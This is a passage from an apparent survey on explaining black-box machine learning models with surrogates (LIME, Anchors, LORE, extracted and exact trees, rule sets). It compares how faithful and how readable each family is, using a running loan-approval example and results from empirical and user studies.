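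A black box with interactions is harder to explain this way, because each weight is an average effect. Suppose LIME's copies of Ana are the eight kinds of applicant, weighted by their closeness to her. Weighted least squares gives a weight of 0.78 to having a guarantor, 0.44 to being young and 0.22 to having savings. But savings make no difference to a young applicant like Ana, so they cannot have affected her result. Their weight comes from the copies in which she is not young.

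The weight on youth depends even more on where the copies are. It is 0.44 near Ana and −0.44 near Ben. If all eight kinds of applicant count equally, the weight is the approval rate of young applicants minus that of everyone else. Both rates are one half, so the weight is zero, even though youth determines which of the other two facts the lender uses.

Ribeiro and colleagues met the same problem when they used LIME to explain why a neural network classified the sentence "This is not bad" as positive. LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad", but they point out that only the combination is responsible for the classification. A reader could easily conclude that "not" makes sentences positive, and would then be wrong about "not good".

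KernelSHAP, a widely used relative of LIME, keeps the regression but weights the copies differently so that the results approximate Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output from adding it, over all orders of adding the features. This average is precisely defined, but it can hide how features interact. For example, if a positive output requires both of two words, each word has a Shapley value of one half, the same as if either word were enough.

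Running LIME twice on the same case can also give different weights, because each run draws new copies. Suppose all eight kinds of applicant are equally likely and count equally. The weight on youth, which should be zero, then has a standard error of about 0.1 with 50 copies and 0.01 with 5,000. With 50 copies, one run might count youth in an applicant's favour and the next against them. If two features are nearly tied for the last of the *K* places, a small change in the sample can swap one for the other.

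In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues call the method fairly robust to sampling noise because of the closeness weights. This robustness depends on how many copies land near the case, since a narrow neighbourhood leaves only a few of them with much weight. Drawing more copies fixes this problem. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* shows that with enough copies, the linear model's weights settle close to values given by an explicit formula, though for the lender these values are the same misleading averages.

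### Global trees: Trepan and model extraction

Craven and Shavlik's Trepan algorithm extracts decision trees from neural networks. It starts with a single leaf and repeatedly splits the leaf with the largest estimated gain in fidelity. When too few training examples reach a node, it generates new inputs that satisfy the tests above that node and queries the network about them. Its tests can also have the form "at least *m* of these *n* conditions", so Trepan can express "at least 3 of 5" in one test, while an ordinary tree needs 20 leaves.

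New inputs matter when fitting a tree because every split divides the data. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) used their algorithm, model extraction, to explain a random forest that predicts diabetes risk. The training data covered 404 patients. After five even splits, each node would have about 13 patients left, too few to choose reliably among 384 features.

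1. Fit a probability distribution to the training inputs. They use a mixture of Gaussians, in effect several overlapping bell-shaped clouds.
2. Start with a single leaf.
3. For each leaf, draw a fixed number of new inputs from the part of the distribution that satisfies every test on the path to it, and query the black box on them. For the diabetes forest the number was 1,000.
4. Find the feature and threshold that best separate the outputs, and split the leaf where this gains the most.
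5. Stop when the tree reaches a set size or no split gains anything.

An older method, Breiman and Shang's born-again trees of 1996, samples inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that do not reach the node, which deep in the tree is nearly all of them. Bastani and colleagues avoid this by calculating how much of each Gaussian lies within the node's limits and sampling only within those limits.

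They also compared the stability of the two methods by extracting ten trees with each and counting how often corresponding nodes had the same feature and threshold. With 2,000 samples, an average of 52% of nodes matched for model extraction and 22% for the older method. With 20,000, the averages were 67% and 25%. So even with 20,000 samples, a third of the tests in a tree from model extraction were likely to differ in another run, and a reader should be careful about attaching meaning to any one of them.

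Bastani and colleagues prove that as the samples grow, the extracted tree converges to the one their procedure would grow from unlimited data. That tree is not necessarily the best of its size. The procedure is greedy, which means that it picks the best split available now without considering what later splits could do. Suppose it grows a tree for the lender, with all eight kinds of applicant equally likely. The best first test would be youth, which leads to a tree with four leaves. But youth alone does nothing to separate approvals from refusals, so its gain is zero. The procedure starts with a guarantor or savings instead, which tie for first place, and it needs six leaves:

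```
guarantor?
  yes: young?
         yes: approve
         no:  savings?
                yes: approve
                no:  refuse
  no:  young?
         yes: refuse
         no:  savings?
                yes: approve
                no:  refuse
```

This tree matches the lender's rule exactly but hides its simple structure. The procedure does worse on parity, where no first split yields any gain, so it stops at a single leaf even with unlimited data.

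Both failures come from the search, and newer algorithms can avoid them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* covers many algorithms that find a provably best tree of limited size for a given data set. Several studies found that replacing greedy trees with optimal ones improved accuracy on new data by a few percentage points. According to the survey, these algorithms could also learn from a black box's outputs. They are slower than greedy algorithms, so some recent methods optimise only the upper levels of the tree and grow the rest greedily. An optimal tree is optimal only for the inputs in the data set, so how those inputs are sampled matters as much as before.

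### Local trees: LORE

A local tree can be much smaller than a global one. Unlike LIME's weights, it also shows which changes would reverse a decision. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method for this called LORE.

"Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems" suggests that LIME's randomly altered copies of a case might not show where the black box's output changes. If nearly all the copies of a refused applicant are also refused, the surrogate has few approvals to learn from. The paper's method, LORE, therefore looks for two equal groups of neighbours, one with the same output as the case and one with the opposite output.

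LORE finds each group with a genetic algorithm that starts with many identical copies of the case. In each of ten generations, the algorithm keeps the highest-scoring candidates, swaps feature values between some of them, and replaces some values at random. A candidate scores one point for having the required output and up to one more for closeness to the case, but loses a point if it is identical to the case. LORE then fits an ordinary decision tree to both groups.

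The reader gets two things from this tree. The path that the case follows becomes a rule for the decision. LORE then examines every path that leads to the opposite output, counts how many of its conditions the case fails, and keeps the paths with the fewest. In the paper's example, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 is refused a loan:

```
if age <= 25 and job = clerk and income <= 900: refuse

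to reverse it:
    income > 900
    or job = other
```

The tree has two more paths to approval, but each would require changing two conditions, so LORE drops them.

Counting conditions is a crude measure of effort, because a small rise in income counts the same as a change of job. Guidotti and colleagues also note that some changes, such as becoming younger, are impossible. LORE takes its suggested changes from the tree and does not query the black box again before showing them. Where the tree is wrong, an applicant could make the suggested changes and still be refused.

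The sampled neighbours are all near the case, so the rule may fail for much higher incomes, even though its condition "income > 900" includes them. The search for neighbours is also random, so another run may produce a different tree.

Exact methods can find the smallest change to an input that actually reverses the output. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes several for random forests and other tree ensembles. These methods can also rule out impossible changes, but they need a mathematical description of the model, so they do not work on a black box.

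### One rule at a time: Anchors

LORE does not guarantee how often its rule holds. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) make such a guarantee the starting point of *Anchors*. They look for a set of conditions, true of the case being explained, under which the black box nearly always gives the same output as it gave for that case. They call such a rule an anchor.

Two quantities define the search. Both depend on a distribution *D* of altered copies of the case. The precision of a rule *A* is the probability that the black box gives a copy *z* the same output as the case *x*, provided that *z* satisfies the rule:

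$$\text{prec}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D}\big[f(z) = f(x) \mid A(z)\big]$$

A rule's coverage is the probability that a copy satisfies it. A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. They prefer the anchor with the highest coverage.

For Ana, if all eight kinds of applicant are equally likely, the candidates are:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
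| no conditions | 1/2 | 1 |
| guarantor | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| young | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| no savings | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| young and guarantor | 1 | 1/4 |
| young and no savings | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| guarantor and no savings | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| all three | 1 | 1/8 |

Only two rules reach a precision of 0.95, and "young and guarantor" has the higher coverage. That rule is the lender's actual reason for approving Ana. For "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the pair of words "not" and "bad", so it keeps together two words that LIME weights separately.

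With many features there are too many rules to list, so the search starts from the empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It keeps the ten best candidates at each stage so that it can recover from a poor early choice. It can only estimate each candidate's precision, by querying the black box.

To save queries, the anchor search repeatedly samples from the candidate rule that looks best and from the rival that could still turn out to be better, until it can distinguish them to within a tolerance of 0.1. Before accepting a rule as an anchor, it keeps sampling until there is at least 95% confidence that the rule's precision is above τ. Generating an explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

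The guarantee covers sampling error, but only for copies drawn from *D*. Suppose 92% of the applicants in *D* were young, with the other facts still evenly split and independent. Then "guarantor" alone would have a precision of 96%, and Ana's anchor would no longer include "young", even though neither the lender nor Ana had changed.

Other weaknesses come from the rule format. Near the point where a black box changes its output, almost any alteration to the input matters, so an anchor has to include nearly every feature. Ribeiro and colleagues show a model that gives a man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000. The anchor has nine conditions, including his race, occupation and country, and a reader learns little from it except that the case is a close call. They concede that LIME's weights may be more useful there. They also think it possible, though unlikely, that two anchors with different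 outputs will apply to the same new case.

A short anchor can be very informative. For example, a model that answers questions about pictures answered "dog" when asked what animal was in a photograph of a dog. The anchor for this answer was the single word "What", and the model also answered "dog" to "What floor is featured in this picture?"

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes the abductive explanation, an exact counterpart of anchors that guarantees the output for every possible input that meets its conditions. One way to find it is to start with all the facts about the case and drop each in turn, restoring any whose removal could change the output. For Ana, this takes three checks and leaves the same two conditions. The guarantee does not depend on *D*, but each check requires a mathematical model of the black box.

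### Fitting rule lists and decision sets

An anchor makes predictions only where its conditions hold, so describing more of the black box takes several anchors. Ribeiro and colleagues choose them greedily to cover as many cases as possible between them. On data about reoffending, a single anchor covered about 5% of cases on average, but ten well-chosen ones covered about half.

A rule list has a default, so it gives an output for every input, but its fifth rule, for example, applies only when none of the first four do.

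The order also makes lists hard to fit, because moving one rule changes which cases reach the rules below it. The CORELS algorithm selects and orders rules from a set of candidates, and proves that no other list built from that set is better. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, it can handle hundreds of thousands of examples but only a limited number of features, because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with them.

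Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec proposed decision sets in 2016 as a more readable alternative. A decision set is a set of short rules that overlap as little as possible. *Anchors* cites their work for the claim that such rules are easier to interpret than lists or trees. A later paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues used decision sets as global surrogates for black boxes.

Rule sets that list only approvals are simpler to fit. One recent method in the survey counts one error for each approved case that no rule covers, and one error for each rule that wrongly covers a refused case. It then picks the rules with the fewest total errors, within a limit on their combined complexity. For the lender, a limit of four conditions is enough to avoid all errors, using the rules "young and guarantor" and "not young and savings".

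When these methods learn from a black box's outputs, they find the best list or set for the inputs someone chose to query.

### Exact trees for whole ensembles

If a random forest's trees are accessible, it can be explained without sampling. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) looks for the smallest single tree that gives the same output as a tree ensemble on every possible input. The name comes from Breiman and Shang, whose trees were only approximate. The method uses the thresholds inside the ensemble, so it does not treat the ensemble as a black box.

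Each threshold in the forest splits the range of one feature. Together, the thresholds divide the input space into cells, and the forest's output is constant within each cell. The problem is therefore finite, but it can be very large. Nine features with four thresholds each make about two million cells, and the algorithm also has to consider about 38 billion box-shaped regions made of neighbouring cells.

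For each region, the algorithm finds the depth of the shallowest exact tree. If all the cells in the region have the same output, the depth is zero. Otherwise, for each possible split, it adds one to the larger of the two parts' depths, then keeps the smallest result. It stores every answer for reuse and skips many regions because a part of a region never needs a deeper tree than the whole.

Vidal and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, and that even checking whether a given tree matches the forest is NP-hard. Turning a logic puzzle into a forest shows why. Suppose the puzzle has 100 clauses, such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to determine whether any assignment of true and false satisfies them all. Build one small tree per clause that votes yes when the clause is satisfied, and add 99 trees that always vote no. The forest then outputs yes only if all 100 clauses are satisfied.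 Confirming that a single leaf that always outputs no matches this forest therefore requires proving that the puzzle has no solution. No fast algorithm is known for this kind of puzzle, called 3-SAT.

The method solved all six data sets tested, using forests of ten trees with a depth of at most three. The slowest data set, breast cancer, took 39 seconds when minimising depth and 23 minutes when minimising the number of leaves. A faster version does not guarantee the smallest tree but still guarantees an exact match. On average, its trees were 23% deeper than the optimum or had 20% more leaves, depending on the measure.

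The smallest exact trees had 227 leaves on average, compared with 51 in all ten trees of the original forest. The breast-cancer tree had 890 leaves, while the tree for a data set called HTRU2 had only 12. Since no smaller tree would be exact, sampling and search are not the reason for their size. If 890 leaves are too many to read, the remaining options are another family of explanations or a less exact match.

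Vidal and colleagues tried the second option. Many of the leaves covered combinations of feature values that never occurred in the training data, some of them impossible, such as a pregnant man. They started from the trees of minimum depth and removed every split that had no training examples on one side. This reduced the average number of leaves from 567 to 33, while accuracy on new data fell only from 80.4% to 80.3%. The pruned tree still matches the forest on every training example, but it is no longer guaranteed to match it on other inputs. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) takes the first option, in a sense, by rebuilding the forest as a tree whose tests can combine several features.

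*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* places exact surrogates at one end of a range and the common ones, which only have to agree with the black box on a finite set of inputs, at the other. Surrogates in between must match the black box exactly, but only on plausible inputs or within a region around one case. Two 2026 papers in the survey apply this idea to shrinking ensembles. One preserves the ensemble's outputs only on inputs that resemble the data, and the other only on inputs that resemble the data and on which the original ensemble is confident.

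## Which family matches black boxes most closely

Fitting each family to many black boxes under a common size limit, and checking whether one consistently comes closest, partly tests the premise that no existing family is good enough everywhere. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 do this with trees, rules and linear models. None includes short programs found by search, so these studies test what Singh and colleagues said about the older families, but not the remedy they proposed.

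### Twelve ways to explain a random forest

The broadest comparison is *Interpreting Random Forests*, which covers 12 methods applied to forests of 500 trees. It uses 11 simulated settings, where the true pattern is known, and 67 public data sets, 28 with numerical outcomes and 39 with classes. Most of the tree methods had to keep at least a tenth of the training examples in every leaf, so their trees could have at most ten leaves. The study ranks the methods by how far their outputs are from the forest's on new data, whether they use the same variables as the forest, how large and accurate their models are, and how long they take to run.

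For numerical outcomes, SLIM (surrogate locally-interpretable models) was closest to the forest on 23 of the 28 public data sets. A SLIM surrogate is a tree with a linear model in each leaf instead of a single value.

SLIM grows its tree greedily, but it scores splits differently from an ordinary tree:

1. For each feature and threshold, it divides the cases into two groups.
2. It fits a separate linear model to each group and adds up the squared errors of both.
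3. It keeps the split with the smallest total, then repeats the process inside each group until the improvement is too small or the tree reaches its size limit.

The lender from the earlier sections shows why this matters. Count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, with all eight kinds of applicant equally common. A single linear model for everyone leaves a total squared error of 1. Splitting on guarantor or savings brings the total down to 0.5, and splitting on youth brings it down to 0. An ordinary greedy tree passes over youth at first, but SLIM starts with it and is finished after one split:

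```
young?
  yes: output = guarantor
  no:  output = savings
```

SLIM still fails on parity once there are three features. After any first split, each half is a parity function of two features, and the best linear model for that is a constant. No split improves the fit, so SLIM stops at the root.

A plain linear model was among the three closest methods on 14 of the 28 data sets, although it beat SLIM on only three. GUIDE, another tree with linear models in its leaves, was also among the top three on 12 of those 14. GUIDE first fits a linear model, then tests whether the cases that model overestimates differ in some feature from the cases it underestimates. It splits on that feature if the split improves the fit enough. Without any splits, a GUIDE tree is a single linear model. *Interpreting Random Forests* takes this pattern to mean that the forest's output on those data sets was itself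 close to a weighted sum, whatever the true relationship in the data. It recommends the plain linear model whenever it does about as well as SLIM, because one set of weights for all cases is easier to understand than a different set for each leaf.

The simulations gave similar results. The linear model and GUIDE came closest to the forest when the outcome was a sum of separate effects. SLIM came closest when the outcome was a product of two sine waves. Node harvest, which averages the predictions of many overlapping rules, came closest when the outcome was a mixture of exponential effects and interactions.

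SLIM's lead comes with added complexity that the study's size figures exclude. The study measures a tree by its splits, so the weights in SLIM's leaves do not count. With 20 features and ten leaves, a SLIM tree can hold 200 weights and still count as nine splits, while a single linear model on the same features counts as 20 parts. A GUIDE tree with no splits counts as zero. In the terms of the 2016 argument, SLIM is a mixture of conditionals and weighted sums, so its success is decent evidence for mixtures, but no evidence that a mixture of fewer than eight nodes would have done as well.

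The results differ when the outcomes are classes, partly because only six of the 12 methods were tested, and SLIM, GUIDE and the linear model were not among them. inTrees had the best average rank. It turns the paths of the forest's trees into candidate rules, removes needless conditions, and builds a rule list by repeatedly adding the rule with the lowest error on the cases not yet covered. Although inTrees measures that error against the true outcomes, its lists matched the forest better than trees fitted to the forest's own outputs did.

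inTrees led on the smallest data sets and on those with the most variables. CTree, which chooses its splits by statistical tests, led where there were few variables, and ordinary CART trees led on the largest data sets. inTrees did badly on a simulated ten-digit recognition task. *Interpreting Random Forests* describes the patterns on public data but does not claim to explain them. Neither the number of classes nor their balance predicted which method led.

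The other goals have other winners:

| Goal, on the public data sets | Numerical outcomes | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs closest to the forest's | SLIM | inTrees |
| Fewest splits or conditions | ART | ART, with CTree close |
| Variables most like the forest's | MRT, then SIRUS | MRT, then inTrees |

The most representative tree (MRT) is the tree in the forest with the smallest average distance from the others, judged by which variables they test and where. The artificial representative tree (ART) is a new tree built one split at a time to minimise the same kind of distance. SIRUS grows a second forest on the first forest's outputs and keeps the rules that recur most often.

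In the simulations, ART needed two to five splits. MRT is an existing tree, so it cannot be shortened, and in one setting it had 671 splits. MRT was also among the worst at reproducing the forest's numerical outputs. So the tree that best shows which variables a forest uses can be far too long to read and a poor guide to what the forest will predict.

Some of these rankings could change. The study used recommended or default settings without tuning and did not prune its trees. Node harvest produced results for only 13 of the 28 numerical data sets because its software failed on the others. But it would take a dramatic change of settings for one method to rank first in every row of the table.

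### Surrogates for a single case

The same split between families appears in local explanations. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) kept LIME's procedure and changed only the surrogate. Their black box was a neural network with four hidden layers. They measured fidelity by R², the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate reproduces on altered copies of the case. A surrogate that matches the black box perfectly scores 1, and one that always gives the average output scores 0.

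| Data set | Linear | Ordinary tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

Of the two ordinary families, the tree scores higher on six data sets and the linear model on two, with wide gaps in both directions. The tree scores three times as high as the linear model on California Housing, but it fails on Diabetes and Ames Housing. Neither family would have been a good choice for all eight data sets.

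The neural tree wins seven of the eight, but it isn't a counterexample to the premise once we consider what a reader would be given. A neural decision tree starts as an ordinary tree rewritten as a small network. The first layer has one unit for each test, which outputs +1 or −1. The second has one unit for each leaf, which outputs +1 only if every test on the path to that leaf has the required result. The final layer adds up the leaves' values. At this stage, the network computes the same function as the tree. The method then replaces each sharp jump from −1 to +1 with a smooth curve, tanh(γ*u*), where *u* is the distance from the threshold and γ sets the steepness, and adjusts all the numbers by gradient descent to fit the black box near the case.

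Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that the result is still readable, because one can trace a path from root to leaf and read off its rules. But because of the smooth curves, every leaf contributes to every output. Take the lender's four-leaf tree, with facts coded as 0 or 1, thresholds at 0.5, and γ set to 1 as in their experiments. The sharp tree gives Ana a score of 1 whether or not she has savings. Before any adjustment, the soft version gives her 0.76 without savings and 0.97 with them, although her path tests only youth and a guarantor.

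Adjusting the numbers can repair the fit. In the paper's illustration on wine data, converting the tree to soft form ruins its decision regions, and training then restores them. The illustration also shows that two models with the same tests can behave very differently. The score of 0.960 on California Housing is for the soft model. A rule read off one path is a different, cruder surrogate, and its fidelity would have to be measured separately.

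The soft model is also less repeatable on some data. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos reran each method on fresh copies of the same case and scored how consistent its feature weights were, where 1 means they always pointed in the same direction. On the Digits data, the linear surrogate scored 0.980 and the neural tree 0.816. They argue that the linear surrogate is consistent because it is inflexible, which is plausible, since its fidelity on Digits is only 0.243.

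*Explanations Go Linear* (Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) has a separate comparison for rules, covering 18 public data sets, each with three kinds of boosted-tree ensemble as the black box. To measure robustness, Piaggesi and colleagues compared a case's explanation with those of up to 20 of its nearest neighbours with the same output, and found the one that differed most. A score of 1 means that even this explanation was identical to the case's own.

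LORE scored 0.225 and Anchors 0.221, while one ordinary tree fitted to the whole data set scored 0.439. This makes sense because a global tree gives every case in a leaf the same rule, whereas LORE and Anchors draw new random samples for each case. Guidotti and Pedreschi helped to create LORE and are also among the authors here, so the result is unlikely to reflect a bias against it. But they also tested another method of their own, a tree fitted to learned combinations of the features, which scored 0.505.

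The same study measures faithfulness by a rank correlation, which is high when cases with similar outputs get similar explanations and cases with different outputs get different ones. This is different from fidelity in the sense of matching the black box's outputs. LORE scored 0.500, Anchors 0.600, the global tree 0.605 and the new method 0.658. A correct explainer can lose points on this measure when two cases get the same output for different reasons, as when the lender approves Ana because of her guarantor and Ben because of his savings.

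Among the methods that give weights instead of rules, LIME was the most robust, at 0.978, but its faithfulness was only 0.230. An explanation that hardly varies between cases will look robust even if it is poor. To test whether rules were correct, Piaggesi and colleagues also built artificial black boxes with known logic. Where that logic was a decision tree, the ordinary global tree recovered the rules best, as they had expected, but a benchmark built from trees tends to favour trees.

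### Control policies written out as code

Another test uses policies, which are models that choose an action based on the current situation, such as which engine of a lunar lander to fire. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) fitted four families of smaller policy to large neural networks that already performed well: linear models, decision trees, oblique trees (whose tests can combine several features in a weighted sum) and very small neural networks. They produced about 40,000 policies, of which some 35,000 were for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games, where the policies received the positions of objects instead of the pixels on the screen.

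Because these policies have to act, Kohler and colleagues could score them by the reward they earned. Small networks tended to do best on the simple control tasks and trees on the Atari games. The best balance of reward and readability came from a small network on LunarLander and a tree on Pong. In Seaquest, where each state consists of 180 numbers, no small policy of any kind reached the score that counted as solving the game.

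Two measures stood in for human judgments of readability. The time a policy takes to choose one action represented the effort of working through a single decision by hand, and the policy's size in bytes represented the effort of reading all of it. The distinction matters for trees, because a decision follows one branch but the file contains every branch. Trees looked more readable than networks when measured by running time, but a network could look more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size.

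Neither number is useful for comparing policies unless they are written in the same language. A network stored as a library object may use fast array operations, while a tree runs its tests one by one, so timing them mostly compares the software. Kohler and colleagues therefore rewrote each policy as plain Python, with every operation written out in sequence. A linear policy for driving a car up a hill becomes three weighted sums, one for each action, followed by comparisons to find the largest. Before this rewriting, policies of the same family got almost the same readability scores even when one had many times more parameters than another. Afterwards, the scores varied with size, as user studies suggest they should.

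Running time and size in bytes are both rough measures of human effort. Python takes about as long to multiply two decimals as to compare them, but a person takes longer to multiply them by hand. A weight printed to six decimal places takes up more bytes than the same weight rounded to two. The rewriting would also have to unroll any loop, so a program's size could change with its input. Kohler and colleagues leave this problem for further work.

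### Objections to fidelity

All these comparisons score a surrogate on how closely it resembles the black box, mostly on how well it matches the black box's outputs. There are several reasons to doubt that this is the right criterion.

Fidelity depends on the inputs used to measure it. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* compared three local methods at six neighbourhood widths: standard LIME, a linear surrogate with better-placed samples, and a surrogate made of connected straight-line pieces fitted to samples placed the same way. For a neural network on the Wine data, LIME's typical error in the predicted probability rose from 0.064 at the narrowest width to 0.499 at LIME's default width. The piecewise surrogate's error rose from 0.008 to 0.202 over the same range.

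Across all the tests in that study, better samples alone cut LIME's error by 47% on average, with the surrogate still linear. Changing the family as well brought the reduction to about 65%. So much of what looks like a weakness of linear models was a weakness of LIME's sampling. (The test points came from the same kind of neighbourhood as the improved samples, which gave the two newer methods an advantage.)

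A global surrogate can have a similar problem. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network on California house prices using only the middle 80% of areas by income, and fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs. The surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.65 both on new data from the middle range and for the highest incomes, but 0.289 for the lowest incomes. Checking the surrogate only on the middle range would not have revealed this drop.

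R² depends on how much the black box's outputs vary as well as on the surrogate's error. Suppose a surrogate is typically off by 0.05. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.5, R² is 0.99. If they have a standard deviation of 0.06, the same error gives an R² of 0.31. A low score can therefore mean a bad surrogate or just a region where the black box's outputs vary little. This is also a reason not to compare R² in one study with average errors in another.

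It makes sense to report fidelity separately for the regions that people care about, but doing so weakens any claim that one family is the most faithful in general.

A surrogate can also match a black box's outputs while using different variables. In one simulation in *Interpreting Random Forests*, the outcome depended on whether exactly one of two features was present. RuleFit, which combines rules and linear terms in one weighted sum, came closest to the forest's outputs but used a noticeably different set of variables from the forest. The paper concludes that matching outputs alone does not justify assuming that the forest uses the same tests as the surrogate.

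If everyone in a lender's records who has a guarantor also has savings, and vice versa, a surrogate that uses only savings will fit those records exactly as well as one that uses only guarantors. More records of the same kind will not separate them, but an explainer can do so by inventing an applicant with a guarantor and no savings and querying the black box. So for a black box that accepts any input, this ambiguity is largely an objection to measuring fidelity on natural data alone. The objection has more force if the invented applicants are so unlike real ones that nobody cares how the model treats them.

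Conversely, a surrogate that describes the world badly may still describe the black box reasonably well. In the simulation with exponential effects, the linear surrogate used about 22 of the 92 variables that had no influence on the outcome, but the forest could have picked up some of the same noise.

Eshbaugh raises a different worry, that a surrogate can be very faithful and still miss whatever makes the black box worth using. He compared three models of medical insurance costs by R² against the true costs. A neural network scored 0.87, a linear model trained directly on the data scored 0.78, and a linear surrogate trained on the network's outputs scored only 0.67. Yet the surrogate's R² against the network was 0.92, which most people would call high.

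A fidelity of 0.92 leaves 8% of the variation in the network's outputs unexplained. The network's R² is nine points higher than the direct linear model's, so that 8% could include nearly everything the network learned beyond a linear fit.

If the surrogate and the direct linear model are both exact least-squares fits scored on the same data, the difference between their scores (0.11) is the part of the network's total error (0.13) that a linear correction would remove. This holds only roughly on new data, but it suggests that the surrogate did worse than the direct model because it copied the network's mistakes, most of which followed a linear pattern. Eshbaugh concludes that people can learn about the model from fidelity, but not necessarily about the task.

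*Interpreting Random Forests* includes a simulation with the lender's structure, where one variable determines which of two groups of other variables matters. SLIM can express this structure directly, and it predicted the true outcome best. But SIRUS, which uses weighted rules, most closely matched the forest, which was trained on only 200 examples.

Rudin makes a more radical objection in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box everywhere, the black box would be unnecessary. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person affected does not know whether theirs is that case. She also argues that a readable model usually need not be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful features. Her best-known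 example is a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences, which predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts.

*Interpreting Random Forests* contains a result that looks like a reply, but the comparison is unfair. On the public data with numerical outcomes, an ordinary tree trained on the true outcomes predicted less accurately than SLIM, GUIDE and the linear surrogate, which had seen only the forest's outputs. But those three belong to richer or different families, and Rudin would be happy to train a tree with linear leaves directly on the data. A fair comparison is between two ordinary trees from the same learner, one trained on outcomes and one on the forest's outputs. In the digit simulations, the tree trained on the forest's outputs did better when there were no irrelevant variables and worse when there were. In Eshbaugh's insurance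 data, the model trained directly on outcomes clearly did better.

A better reply is that explaining a model and replacing it often answer different questions. A rejected applicant, a journalist or a regulator may be able to query a lender's model but not replace it. They want to know what that model does, and a better, readable model would not tell them. Rudin's case is much stronger when the lender itself is choosing, but it still depends on a readable model being good enough. On the insurance data, the direct linear model lost nine points of R², and no small policy could play Seaquest.

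Kohler and colleagues' work suggests a compromise for the cases in between. If a small policy fitted to a large network earns enough reward, it can replace the network instead of serving as an explanation of it. How faithfully the policy matches the network then no longer matters.

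## Which family people understand best

The fourth premise of the 2016 argument is that short programs stay readable, but Singh and colleagues did not test this on people. Kohler and colleagues used running times and file sizes as proxies for a reader's effort. Other researchers have tested trees, rules and weighted sums on readers, and a few have tested something that looked like a program.

Intuitiveness is how easily the intended reader can use an explanation correctly. Experimenters have measured whether people can predict the model's output for a given input (forward simulation), whether they can say what to change in an input to alter the output (counterfactual simulation), whether they can still do both when they can no longer see the explanation, and whether they like the explanation. A family can do well on one measure and badly on another.

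### Predicting the output

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, compared trees with weighted sums on every measure except how much people liked them. They trained one neural network to classify wines by quality and another to classify mushrooms as edible or not, each using six features. They then fitted a global tree and a global linear surrogate to each network. The screen labelled the two outputs "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that knowing about wine would not help participants.

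In the main experiment, 340 people recruited online saw the tree, the weights, or a hybrid that showed one of the two at random on each trial. Everyone made 40 predictions and saw the network's actual output after each one. They then tried 40 times to change the network's output by altering one feature. The explanation was on screen for some trials and hidden for others. Another 300 people failed a short comprehension check and did not take part, so the results apply to people who could already follow the display.

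Rawshan and colleagues chose cases so that the network gave each of its two outputs on half of them and each surrogate agreed with the network on 90%. A reader who guessed would predict the network's output correctly 50% of the time, and one who followed the surrogate perfectly would do so 90% of the time.

On the mushroom data, people who could see a decision tree predicted correctly 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for people who could see weights. Following either explanation perfectly would have given 90% accuracy, so the gap must come from how people used them. On the wine data, the tree group scored 74.8%, and the paper reports no clear difference between trees and weights while the explanation was visible. The paper bases its claim that weights suit the wine data on the trials with the explanation hidden and on the counterfactual task.

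In an earlier round, 24 students thought aloud while doing the same tasks. Those with a tree all followed much the same steps: they started at the top, compared one feature with its threshold, took the matching branch and repeated. One student compared an alcohol level of 13 with 11, then vinegar taint with 0.56, then sulphates of 0.77 with 0.5, and arrived at Type 2.

Some students with the weights multiplied each value by its weight and added up the results, rounding heavily and ignoring small terms. Others looked at whether each value was high or low and whether its weight was positive or negative, then went by their overall impression. These rough methods work when the total is far from zero, but one student found it hard to decide when the total was close to zero. This may be why the weights did badly on mushrooms, where the features have less linear effects.

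To estimate which methods the 340 participants used, Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of a reader, called CoXAM, and fitted it to each person's answers. CoXAM gives each strategy a value,

$$V = P(\text{correct}) - \gamma\,T$$

where *T* is the expected time in seconds and γ is how much accuracy the person will give up to save a second. If γ is 0.01, a strategy that saves two seconds is worth using unless it costs more than two percentage points of accuracy.

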